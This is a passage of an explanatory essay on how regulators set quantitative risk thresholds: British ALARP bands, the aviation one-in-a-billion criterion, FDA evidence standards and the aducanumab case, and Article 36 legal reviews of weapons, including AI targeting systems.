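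The test for what is reasonably practicable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. The Board argued that it could not reasonably shore up every roadway in its mines, but it lost. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a precaution only after showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

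On its own, this test would allow an extremely dangerous activity if every precaution were expensive enough. The HSE's risk bands address this. They grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that the HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988 and for industry in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

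| Band | Worker's yearly risk of death | Public's yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must become safer or stop, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk until doing more would be grossly disproportionate |
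| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The HSE does not usually press for more |

The upper limit for workers is close to the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as deep-sea fishing. The HSE made the public's limit ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. Starr had estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, so a regulator who relied on his study would have set a very different limit for the public.

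For the public, the middle band covers a hundredfold range of risk, and within it the cost test decides. Suppose an explosion at a fuel depot would kill 20 neighbours, and its chance is 1 in 20,000 a year. Each neighbour's risk is then 1 in 20,000, which is in the middle band. Over the depot's remaining 25 years, the expected number of deaths is

20 × 1/20,000 × 25 = 0.025.

A new shut-off system would prevent four in five explosions and so avert an expected 0.02 deaths. If the analyst values preventing a death at £2 million, the system is worth £40,000, which is less than its £100,000 cost.

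An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system because its £100,000 cost exceeds its £40,000 benefit. Under the British test, the depot must install it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The HSE has never fixed a general ratio at which that happens, but in evidence to the Sizewell inquiry it suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for higher ones. At a ratio of 2, the depot could refuse to spend more than £80,000 and would not need the system, but at 3 the limit would rise to £120,000 and the depot would have to install it.

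The HSE argues that most cases need no such calculation. Inspectors usually ask whether the operator follows established good practice for that kind of hazard, and reserve detailed calculation for new or complicated hazards. The duty also becomes stricter as safety equipment gets cheaper, whereas an operator that has met a fixed limit has no legal reason to improve. But the duty is less predictable than a fixed limit. Behrens and Özcan note that risk reduction can look different from one British nuclear site to the next, and the regulator has to judge each site individually.

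Parliament sets the duty, the courts interpret it, and the HSE publishes the bands as guidance. The operator assesses the risk. At a nuclear site, the operator does this in a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation reviews it before approving the site. Most ordinary workplaces need no such approval. An inspector can stop dangerous work, but an employer may not learn whether its precautions were enough until a court considers them after an accident.

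### One in a billion flight hours

For large airliners, the American and European aviation authorities require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a state that one or more faults can put the aircraft in, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. The authorities give a figure for "extremely improbable" in their guidance, though not in the regulations themselves. It is an average of no more than one occurrence per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

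Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains where the number came from:

1. In the historical record, operational and airframe-related causes produced about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of those accidents resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems, which is one per 10 million hours.
3. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together may occur at most once in 10 million hours.
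4. An airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Sharing the total equally gives each of them one in a billion.

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary, but it gives each condition a fixed share of the target. Without fixed shares, engineers would have to analyse every system together before anyone could say whether an aircraft met the target. With them, the team working on the brakes can finish before the team working on the autopilot. But if a modern aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be one accident per million hours, which is as bad as the old rate for all causes in step 1. The criterion has also stayed the same while accident rates have fallen a long way.

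A billion hours is about 114,000 years, but a large fleet accumulates hours quickly. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, a failure condition at its limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring. A hundred such conditions would cause about nine accidents on average, although in practice many conditions are well inside the limit.

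No test programme could run long enough to observe such a rate, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of components. If each of two control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared software fault, the rate is at least one in 100 million hours, and the design exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. To address this weakness, the authorities also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is.

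The aviation authority sets the threshold and approves new designs, each of which needs a type certificate from the authority. The manufacturer does most of the assessment. In the United States, the manufacturer's employees also do much of the checking on the authority's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how much can depend on the assessor's judgement. Its flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", for which the guidance allows one occurrence in 100,000 hours, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not adequately considered how pilots would react to several alarms at once. Had Boeing classified the failure as catastrophic, the limit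 would have been 10,000 times stricter, and relying on a single sensor would also have broken the second requirement.

### What the risk models leave out

A risk estimate covers only the causes that analysts put into the model. The NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The quality of a plant's management is also hard to include. In 1987 the advisory committee said the available methods dealt mainly with system design, and proposed a separate objective for how well a plant is run. The NRC agreed that operation was vital to safety but said nobody could quantify it in the same way. It told its staff to treat operation as a major source of uncertainty.

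The goals also leave out harms other than death, so an accident that made a region uninhabitable but killed nobody would not count against them. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, NRC staff recognised that contaminated land could be a major loss to society. In 2000 they advised against a numerical goal for it because the tools for predicting contamination were too weak. The question came up again after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and the NRC chose to improve its guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead of setting a goal.

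Risk estimates can be unstable even for the causes that analysts include. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the NRC, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee nuclear plants with the same owner and the same basic design. In the first calculations, an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was only twice as likely.

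The advisory committee had conceded most of this in 1987, when it wrote that nobody could calculate risk precisely, given gaps in the data, physics and analysis, and that the regulations needed enough margin to allow for this. It still thought the goals would help regulators and companies make more balanced and consistent decisions. This is a good argument for using risk estimates to find a plant's weakest system or to compare two possible repairs, since many of the errors will affect both sides of the comparison. It is a much weaker argument for basing a decision on whether a plant's core damage frequency is 0.9 or 1.1 in 10,000, because a recalculation can change the comparison between two similar plants by a factor of six.

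## When is a medicine good enough to approve?

Aviation and nuclear regulators mostly have to calculate the risk of serious accidents, because these are too rare to observe in a test. Drug agencies can observe much more, because they can require a company to give its drug to some patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to others, then compare the results. But those results still come in degrees, since a drug may help a little or a lot, and the evidence from the trial may be strong or weak.

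In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug only if there is "substantial evidence" that it works. The FDA must also find the drug safe for its intended use, which in practice means judging that its benefits outweigh its risks. A drug with serious side effects may therefore need a larger or more certain benefit than a drug with mild side effects.

### From a phrase to a decision

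Congress has required drug makers to show safety since 1938 and effectiveness since 1962. The law defines substantial evidence of effectiveness as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. It does not define any of these terms numerically.

The FDA interprets the phrase in regulations and guidance. Its regulations describe what makes a trial adequate, such as a suitable control group and a reliable measure of how patients respond. Its latest guidance is a draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Guidance binds neither the FDA nor companies, though a company that ignores it takes a large risk.

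The company developing a drug, called the sponsor, designs and pays for most of the trials. Small phase 1 and phase 2 trials look for a safe and promising dose, and larger phase 3 trials usually test whether the drug works. A pivotal trial is one the sponsor relies on as its main evidence. The FDA advises sponsors to discuss their plans with the agency by the end of phase 2.

Those discussions cover the primary endpoint, the main outcome the trial will measure. For a heart drug, it might be whether a patient dies or has a heart attack within three years. The choice can matter as much as any statistical cut-off, because a drug that shortens hospital stays without saving lives will pass on one endpoint and fail on another. The sponsor has to choose before seeing the results. If it could pick the best of 20 unrelated outcomes afterwards, a drug with no effect would have about a 40% chance of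 appearing to help on at least one.

A sponsor can ask the FDA for a written agreement on a trial's design, called a special protocol assessment. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can abandon the agreement only if it finds a substantial new scientific problem or the sponsor consents. Less formal understandings protect sponsors less. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reported that the FDA had recently reversed its advice to several companies.

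After the trials, the sponsor submits its data, FDA reviewers analyse them, and a senior FDA official makes the decision. Congress and the FDA are therefore the setters, the sponsor and the reviewers are the assessors, and the official is the approver. Two groups of outside experts also take part, but neither can approve a drug:

- An advisory committee discusses an application in public and votes on questions that the FDA has written. The FDA decides whether to convene one and does not have to follow its vote.
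- A data monitoring board looks at the results while a trial is still running, when the sponsor and the patients' doctors do not know who is receiving the drug. The board can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. It cannot decide that the drug deserves approval, and it should not change the endpoint after seeing which group is doing better.

### The 5% convention

Even if a drug does nothing, the patients who take it may do better by luck than those who don't. Statisticians therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. By convention, a trial succeeds if the p-value is below 5%. The test is two-sided, so half of the 5% covers results in which the drug looks harmful, and an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work.

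For decades the FDA generally asked for two successful trials. If the trials are independent, an ineffective drug passes both with probability

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625.

Out of 10,000 ineffective drugs, about 250 would pass one trial, but only about 6 would pass two.

The second trial also makes it harder for effective drugs to pass. Sponsors often make a trial large enough to give an effective drug a 90% chance of success, which statisticians call 90% power. The chance of passing two such trials is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the share of effective drugs that fail rises from 10% to 19%.

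A single trial with twice as many patients could do better on both counts. If the FDA required a one-sided p-value below 0.000625, an ineffective drug would be no more likely to pass this trial than to pass two ordinary trials, and an effective drug would have about a 91% chance of passing. Makary, the FDA's commissioner until May 2026, made a similar point about statistical power when he previewed the agency's new policy in December 2025, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

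But this calculation covers only errors due to chance. If doctors can guess from side effects who is taking the drug, for example, their ratings may favour it however many patients enrol. A second trial with the same design may repeat the mistake. The FDA notes that two trials with different designs can be more persuasive because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

Even when a trial yields a low p-value, FDA officials must judge whether the drug's effect is clinically meaningful, and they have no general figure for how large it must be. In a very large trial, for example, a blood-pressure drug could produce a statistically significant improvement too small for any patient to notice.

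### Non-inferiority margins

Giving patients a placebo can be unethical when a good treatment already exists. The sponsor can instead compare its drug with the existing one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. The trial must rule out any loss of benefit larger than a set limit, called the non-inferiority margin.

Suppose earlier trials show that an old drug prevents at least 3 strokes per 100 patients. The FDA and the sponsor agree that a new drug must keep at least half of this benefit, so the margin is 1.5 extra strokes per 100. In the trial, 6.0% of patients on the old drug and 6.5% on the new one have a stroke. With 4,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to 1.56 extra strokes per 100, so the drug fails. With 5,000 in each group and the same stroke rates, the interval extends to 1.45, so the drug passes.

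The FDA can use statistics to estimate how much benefit the old drug provides, but not to decide how much of that benefit patients should be willing to give up. If the new drug had to keep two-thirds of the benefit, the margin would be 1.0 and the drug would fail even with 5,000 patients in each group. A drug that is easier to take or causes less bleeding might justify the looser margin.

The method also assumes that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did before. If it does not, perhaps because the patients have a different form of the disease, the two drugs could look equally good even though neither works.

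### Early stopping boundaries

Data monitoring boards face a related problem when deciding whether to stop a trial early. If the drug is saving lives, continuing the trial deprives the control group of it. But each extra look at the data makes it more likely that an ineffective drug will appear to work by chance. Testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end raises the overall chance of a false positive to about 8%.

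A stopping boundary prevents this by requiring stronger evidence early in the trial. One common version, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and below about 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Suppose that halfway through a trial, 60 of the 500 patients on placebo have died, compared with 40 of the 500 on the drug. The p-value is about 0.035. That would be a success in an ordinary final analysis, but it does not cross the boundary, so the trial would normally continue. If 70 patients on placebo had died, the p-value would be about 0.002 and the board could recommend stopping.

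Another boundary could keep the same 5% rate but make it easier to stop the trial early and harder to succeed at the end. The choice affects how long control patients go without a drug that may work, and how much doctors will know about its side effects when it goes on sale.

### One pivotal trial by default

The 1962 law used the plural "investigations", which the FDA generally read as requiring at least two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence". This evidence might come from trials in a related disease or from research on how the drug works.

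Single-trial approvals later became common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that 59.1% of new drugs approved in 2016 had three or more supporting trials. By 2024 only 5.6% did, and 69.4% had one.

In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, and Marty Makary, the agency's commissioner, made one trial the official default. They argued in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that two trials made more sense when scientists knew less biology. Researchers can now often show that a drug reaches its target and changes the course of the disease in the expected way. They also argued that several badly designed trials can all mislead, so reviewers should spend their time scrutinising one good trial. They put the cost of a pivotal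 trial at $30 million to $150 million, and hoped that lower costs would weaken the industry's case for high prices.

Their biological argument depends on how many of the drugs entering trials actually work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials with 90% power:

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Ineffective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 450 | About 12 |
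| 500 | Two | 405 | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 | One | 90 | About 22 |
| 100 | Two | 81 | Fewer than 1 |

If half of the drugs work, a second trial keeps about 12 ineffective drugs off the market, but also 45 effective ones. If only a tenth work, it keeps out about 22 ineffective drugs and 9 effective ones, and without it one in five approved drugs would be ineffective. Prasad and Makary allow for this difference to some extent, since they would still consider requiring two trials for a drug whose mechanism is vague or unspecific.

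The table leaves out confirmatory evidence, which could screen out some of the ineffective drugs. To match a second trial, it would have to screen out 39 of every 40 ineffective drugs that pass the first. Trials of the same drug in a closely related disease might come close. A plausible explanation of how the drug works probably would not, because many drugs that failed in phase 3 had one.

Some critics objected to how the officials had made the decision. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and complained that "two guys wrote a two-page editorial". Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the other factors in the article reasonable but thought it left too little room for the necessary detail. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's work on cancer drugs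 for many years, said the policy and the way it became public had contributed to his departure.

Others defended replication. Narayan and colleagues called it a core scientific principle because a second study helps show that the first result was not due to chance or bias. *From Signal to Certainty*, an article about the lung disease COPD, points out that major trials exclude more than half of patients with the disease. A single trial may therefore give a sound result that does not apply to many of them.

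A second trial also protects against accidents. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* considers a hypothetical 4% chance that a problem such as badly stored doses ruins a trial's data. With two independent trials, the chance of losing both and having no usable data falls to 0.16%.

People also disagree about how much the policy changes, since most new drugs already relied on one trial. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted by BioSpace, expected the FDA to keep asking for two trials for common diseases. He thought the main change was in bargaining power. Sponsors used to have to persuade the FDA that one trial was enough, but now the FDA has to explain why it wants a second.

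### The 2026 draft guidance

In June 2026 the FDA put the policy into its revised draft guidance, which describes two ways to gain approval with a single trial:

1. The sponsor combines an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA generally expects this to come from other well-controlled trials, either of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs.
2. The sponsor runs a "highly persuasive" trial and supports it with evidence from earlier phases. Such a trial would typically measure something like death or irreversible harm, find a large benefit, and have few missing data.

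The FDA also warns that the usual 2.5% level may be too lenient for a single trial when there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work. It does not say what level it would require instead, or how large a benefit makes a trial highly persuasive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that companies ask for examples. For now, FDA officials still decide much of the threshold case by case.

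The European Medicines Agency has accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but it expects "exceptionally compelling" results and statistical evidence considerably stronger than the conventional 5% significance threshold requires. Clinical Supply Leader reports that the agency's leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a rigid default. A company that wants to sell its drug on both continents may therefore still run a second trial.

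The American policy has so far survived the departures of Makary and Prasad, who introduced it. Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) reported that Makary left in May 2026, and Prasad has also left his post. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026) describes a private letter to a member of Congress in which the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, promised in July to return to conventional ways of announcing policy. By then an official draft guidance already included the one-trial default. Public comments closed on 22 September, and the guidance was still a draft in early December. The FDA plans to withdraw its 1998 guidance once it finishes the new one.

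### Surrogate endpoints

Some benefits take years to appear. A trial can finish sooner if it measures a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood count or the size of a tumour, that is supposed to predict how patients will feel, function or survive.

Surrogates sometimes work very well. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. Prasad and Makary note that deaths from the disease later fell so sharply that the drop is visible in national statistics.

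Other surrogates have misled doctors badly. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting these drugs to prevent sudden death. A large trial tested two of them, encainide and flecainide. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but made patients more likely to die.

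The FDA deals with this uncertainty by sorting surrogates into two groups. A surrogate that researchers have validated as a predictor of benefit can support ordinary approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, a route the FDA created in 1992 for serious diseases. The sponsor normally has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

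Accelerated approval still requires substantial evidence, but the evidence can be about the surrogate. A trial can show conclusively that a drug lowers some measurement without showing much about whether patients will benefit. "Reasonably likely" to predict benefit is therefore a second principle that admits degrees within the first, and nobody has defined it numerically.

### Aducanumab

The most disputed use of accelerated approval was for aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen tested it in two phase 3 trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. In March 2019 the company stopped both because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

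Further data then showed a statistically significant benefit in one of the trials, EMERGE. Patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, or about 22% less. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. Biogen argued that too few patients in ENGAGE had received the full high dose for long enough. Some FDA reviewers found this persuasive, but the agency's statistical reviewer did not.

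In November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes. FDA officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate.

In June 2021 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval on the grounds that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not put that question to the committee. Three committee members resigned. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report the results of a confirmatory trial.

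Other institutions then applied their own thresholds. Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year, and about a third of patients on the high dose had developed brain swelling visible on scans. The European agency's expert committee recommended refusal in December 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Medicare pays only for treatment that is "reasonable and necessary", so a drug can meet the FDA's standard and still fail Medicare's. Few patients took aducanumab, and in January 2024 Biogen abandoned it and ended the confirmatory trial, citing a change in priorities.

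Nobody therefore knows whether aducanumab would have helped. In late 2022, a large trial of a similar drug, lecanemab, found 27% less decline than with placebo. That result gives some support to the FDA's reasoning that removing amyloid could help, but it doesn't show that aducanumab would have.

The case is also relevant to the one-trial default. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, the FDA would have seen a positive trial, supported by strong evidence that the drug removed amyloid, and no contrary result. Biogen would probably have dropped the drug if it had run only ENGAGE. Under the current draft, a well-run trial showing no effect can cast doubt on a positive one, but this safeguard works only when there is a second trial.

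In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes. The FDA must also set the trial's conditions by the time of approval, and sponsors must report progress every six months. These changes would probably have led to an earlier answer about aducanumab, since Biogen did not start its confirmatory trial until 2022. But Congress kept the words "reasonably likely" and left advisory votes non-binding, so the FDA could still make the same decision.

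The FDA may be becoming more cautious about surrogates in general. In its June 2026 draft, it prefers clinical endpoints whenever they are feasible, and Arnold & Porter asks whether this means the agency will use accelerated approval less often.

### Should the cut-off depend on the disease?

The 2.5% level applies by convention to pancreatic cancer and hay fever alike. Yet wrongly rejecting a drug is much worse when patients will otherwise die, so the argument from inductive risk suggests that the cut-off should vary. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated by how much in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* Their method has four main steps:

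1. Assume that a new drug either works or has no benefit, with equal probability, and that it may cause side effects in both cases.
2. Estimate the cost of each mistake. Wrongly approving a drug exposes future patients to side effects for nothing, and wrongly rejecting one leaves them with a disease that it could have treated. The economists estimated these harms from American data on early death and disability.
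3. Add the cost to the people in the trial, some of whom will receive the worse treatment.
4. Find the number of patients and the cut-off that together give the lowest expected cost.

In a simplified example, half of all drugs work, and a trial has 90% power at the usual 2.5% significance level. If the size of the trial is fixed, the cut-off moves with how harmful it is to approve a drug that doesn't work, relative to rejecting one that does.

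| Relative cost | Best false-positive rate | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval is 10 times worse | 1.0% | 18% |
| Both are equally bad | 5.3% | 5% |
| Wrong rejection is 10 times worse | 18% | 1% |

In this example, the usual 2.5% is the best choice only if a wrong approval is about three times as bad as a wrong rejection. Using it therefore implies a value judgment, even if nobody made one deliberately.

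Isakov and his colleagues applied their full model to 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, the best false-positive rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, around ten times the usual level. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of the people who have it, the best rate was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this measure, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

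These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If only 100 out of 1,000 did, a false-positive rate of 27.8% would let through about 250 ineffective drugs. Even if every effective drug passed, about 70% of the approved drugs would be ineffective. A looser cut-off could make this worse by encouraging companies to test weaker candidates.

The model also counts only side effects as the harm of a wrong approval, but families and insurers would pay for a drug that does nothing, and patients might take it instead of joining a trial of something better. Average figures for death and disability don't measure how much risk a particular patient would accept. One person with pancreatic cancer may want to try anything, while another may prefer to avoid months of side effects.

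The FDA has moved partway towards varying the cut-off. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* describes a January 2026 draft that would let sponsors base a trial's success criteria on the seriousness of the disease and the consequences of each error. In its June draft, the FDA says it may accept a level above 2.5% in some circumstances, and that many patients with serious diseases have told it they would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. The sponsor must propose the level before the trial and persuade FDA officials to agree. The June draft gives no figures for particular diseases, so a patient group that considers 2.5% too strict for its disease cannot look up what the FDA would accept.

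## Who decides whether a new weapon may be fielded?

A government that wants a new weapon conducts its own legal review, whereas a drug company needs an outside agency's approval before it can sell a drug. The main international rule on weapon reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 member states. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break any international law that binds that state. The duty also covers new "means" of warfare, such as targeting equipment, and new "methods", such as attacking with swarms of drones.

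Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a state must not field a weapon if every use of it would be unlawful. If only some uses would be unlawful, the state must restrict how its forces use the weapon.

### How a state reviews itself

The duty to review a weapon starts when a state first studies it, although a light review is enough at that point. Reviewers usually look harder once development begins, and they must be satisfied before the weapon enters service. A state that buys a weapon can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another government's review. Britain, for example, reviews equipment that foreign forces already use.

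Article 36 lets each state choose its reviewers. Some states have standing committees, but a single official or a commander with a legal adviser can also conduct the review. Buchan doubts that a commander could review an AI system properly, because the people who understand it are unlikely to be on the battlefield. Even specialist lawyers will need help from engineers, including the manufacturer's.

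States make the law together through treaties, but a single government then interprets that law, reviews the weapon against it and makes the final decision. It has no duty to publish the review. Governments often classify reviews for genuine security reasons, but Buchan notes that the secrecy allows some reviews to be less thorough than others and makes outsiders doubt that some happen at all. Australia has published a guide to its procedure, and France has proposed that states exchange information about theirs, but neither step would show an outsider why a particular weapon passed.

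Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Even if all of them belonged to the treaty, they would make up less than 12% of its members. The number that conduct reviews could be higher, since a state may keep the whole procedure secret.

### Does the duty bind states outside the treaty?

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I. They would still have a duty to review weapons if the protocol's Article 36 had become customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

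Arguments for a customary duty to review new weapons include the large number of states that have joined the treaty and the review duty that states had already accepted in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But most members don't appear to comply with Article 36, which makes it hard to call compliance a general practice. The conduct of non-members matters most, because no treaty explains it. Of these states, only the United States and Israel are known to hold reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that Article 36 does not reflect customary law. Israel describes reviews as the "best instrument" for ensuring that its weapons are lawful, but has not called them a customary obligation.

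All states must "respect and ensure respect for" international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that a state cannot do this without reviewing its weapons. Buchan agrees, but finds this duty to review narrower than the one in Article 36. It would require the United States to check a finished drone against humanitarian law before fielding it, but not to review the drone while it was still a research project or check it against human rights or environmental law.

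### Which legal tests come in degrees?

A reviewer first checks whether a treaty specifically bans or restricts the weapon, then applies the general rules of war. The reviewer judges the weapon by its normal or expected use, since almost any weapon could be misused. Article 36 does not require the reviewer to consider whether the weapon is ethical, effective or worth its cost.

Specific bans come close to yes-or-no tests. The states that signed the 1868 declaration renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, and a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The answer can differ between countries, because a cluster bomb is illegal for a state that has joined the treaty against it but may be legal for a neighbour that has not.

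The general rules leave much more to judgment:

- A weapon must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The reviewer has to compare injuries with military advantage, which have no common unit. Buchan applies this rule to an autonomous weapon that sets things on fire. He would approve it only for use against structures and vehicles with nobody in them.
- A weapon must not be indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A rocket that might land anywhere in a city fails, and a missile that reliably lands within five metres of its target normally passes. The law gives no distance at which the answer changes.
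- An attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Both depend on the target and the moment, so a reviewer cannot settle them in advance, but can ask whether the weapon makes them harder to obey.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause adds a further test. Under the clause, people remain protected by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. If the clause is an independent rule, a reviewer could reject an autonomous weapon because the public finds it abhorrent for a machine to choose whom to kill. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this reading. He treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules, and the United States has denied that it prohibits any particular weapon. An independent rule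 would be very hard to apply consistently, because a reviewer would have to decide whose conscience counts and how strongly people must object.

### An AI weapon approved under conditions

Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle that selects targets and fires a machine gun at them by itself. It distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather.

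He gives no figures, so suppose that in tests the vehicle mistakes 0.2% of civilians for fighters in good conditions and 6% in bad conditions, and recognises 90% of fighters in both. Even if the trials were large enough for the reviewer to trust these rates, the reviewer could not tell from them how many civilians the vehicle would shoot, because that also depends on how many it meets. The table assumes that it meets 1,000 people and fires at everyone it takes for a fighter.

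| Place | Conditions | Civilians fired on | Fighters fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town: 950 civilians, 50 fighters | Good | 1.9 | 45 |
| Town: 950 civilians, 50 fighters | Bad | 57 | 45 |
| Evacuated border strip: 20 civilians, 980 fighters | Good | 0.04 | 882 |
| Evacuated border strip: 20 civilians, 980 fighters | Bad | 1.2 | 882 |

In the town in bad conditions, the vehicle would fire on more civilians than fighters, so a reviewer could hardly say it distinguishes between them. On the border strip in good conditions, it would fire on one civilian for every 22,000 fighters. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about the other two rows. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify what percentage of doubt is too much. A reviewer might compare the vehicle with soldiers doing the same job if the army had measured how often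 its soldiers mistakenly fire on civilians.

The reviewer could therefore approve the vehicle only for evacuated areas, at up to 15 km/h, on level ground and in clear weather. Under any other conditions, the reviewer could require an operator to confirm every target. The manufacturer can build the speed limit into the software, but a commander has to judge whether an area still counts as evacuated after some families have gone back for their animals.

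An error rate measured in tests may also not hold in war. Buchan points out that developers often cannot explain why a modern AI system behaves as it does, so a good test record may be partly luck. The training data may not cover the places where the army later fights. An enemy can also try to fool the system, for example by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military vehicle. Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defence or stable surroundings, or require direct human control, and should reject it if those limits would not work.

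### Does software that recommends targets need a review?

Many military AI systems don't fire anything. Lavender, which Israel used in the war that began in Gaza in 2023, combined data to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. Human analysts checked the suggestions, and officers decided whom to attack.

Buchan argues that Lavender still needed a review. He relies on a common definition of a "means" of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Software that picks out possible targets meets that definition even if a person makes every final decision, whereas software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. However, the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", so its lawyers must ask whether the software is an integral part of a weapon. A targeting sensor inside a missile clearly is, but a program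 that sends a list of targets to a headquarters, where officers choose among many weapons, is much harder to classify.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the Pentagon treat software that directs other weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Under Pentagon policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. CSIS would extend this definition to such software, and expects the new version to cover any AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read strictly, though, the new definition would exclude a program whose suggestions a person has to approve, even if that person approved them in seconds.

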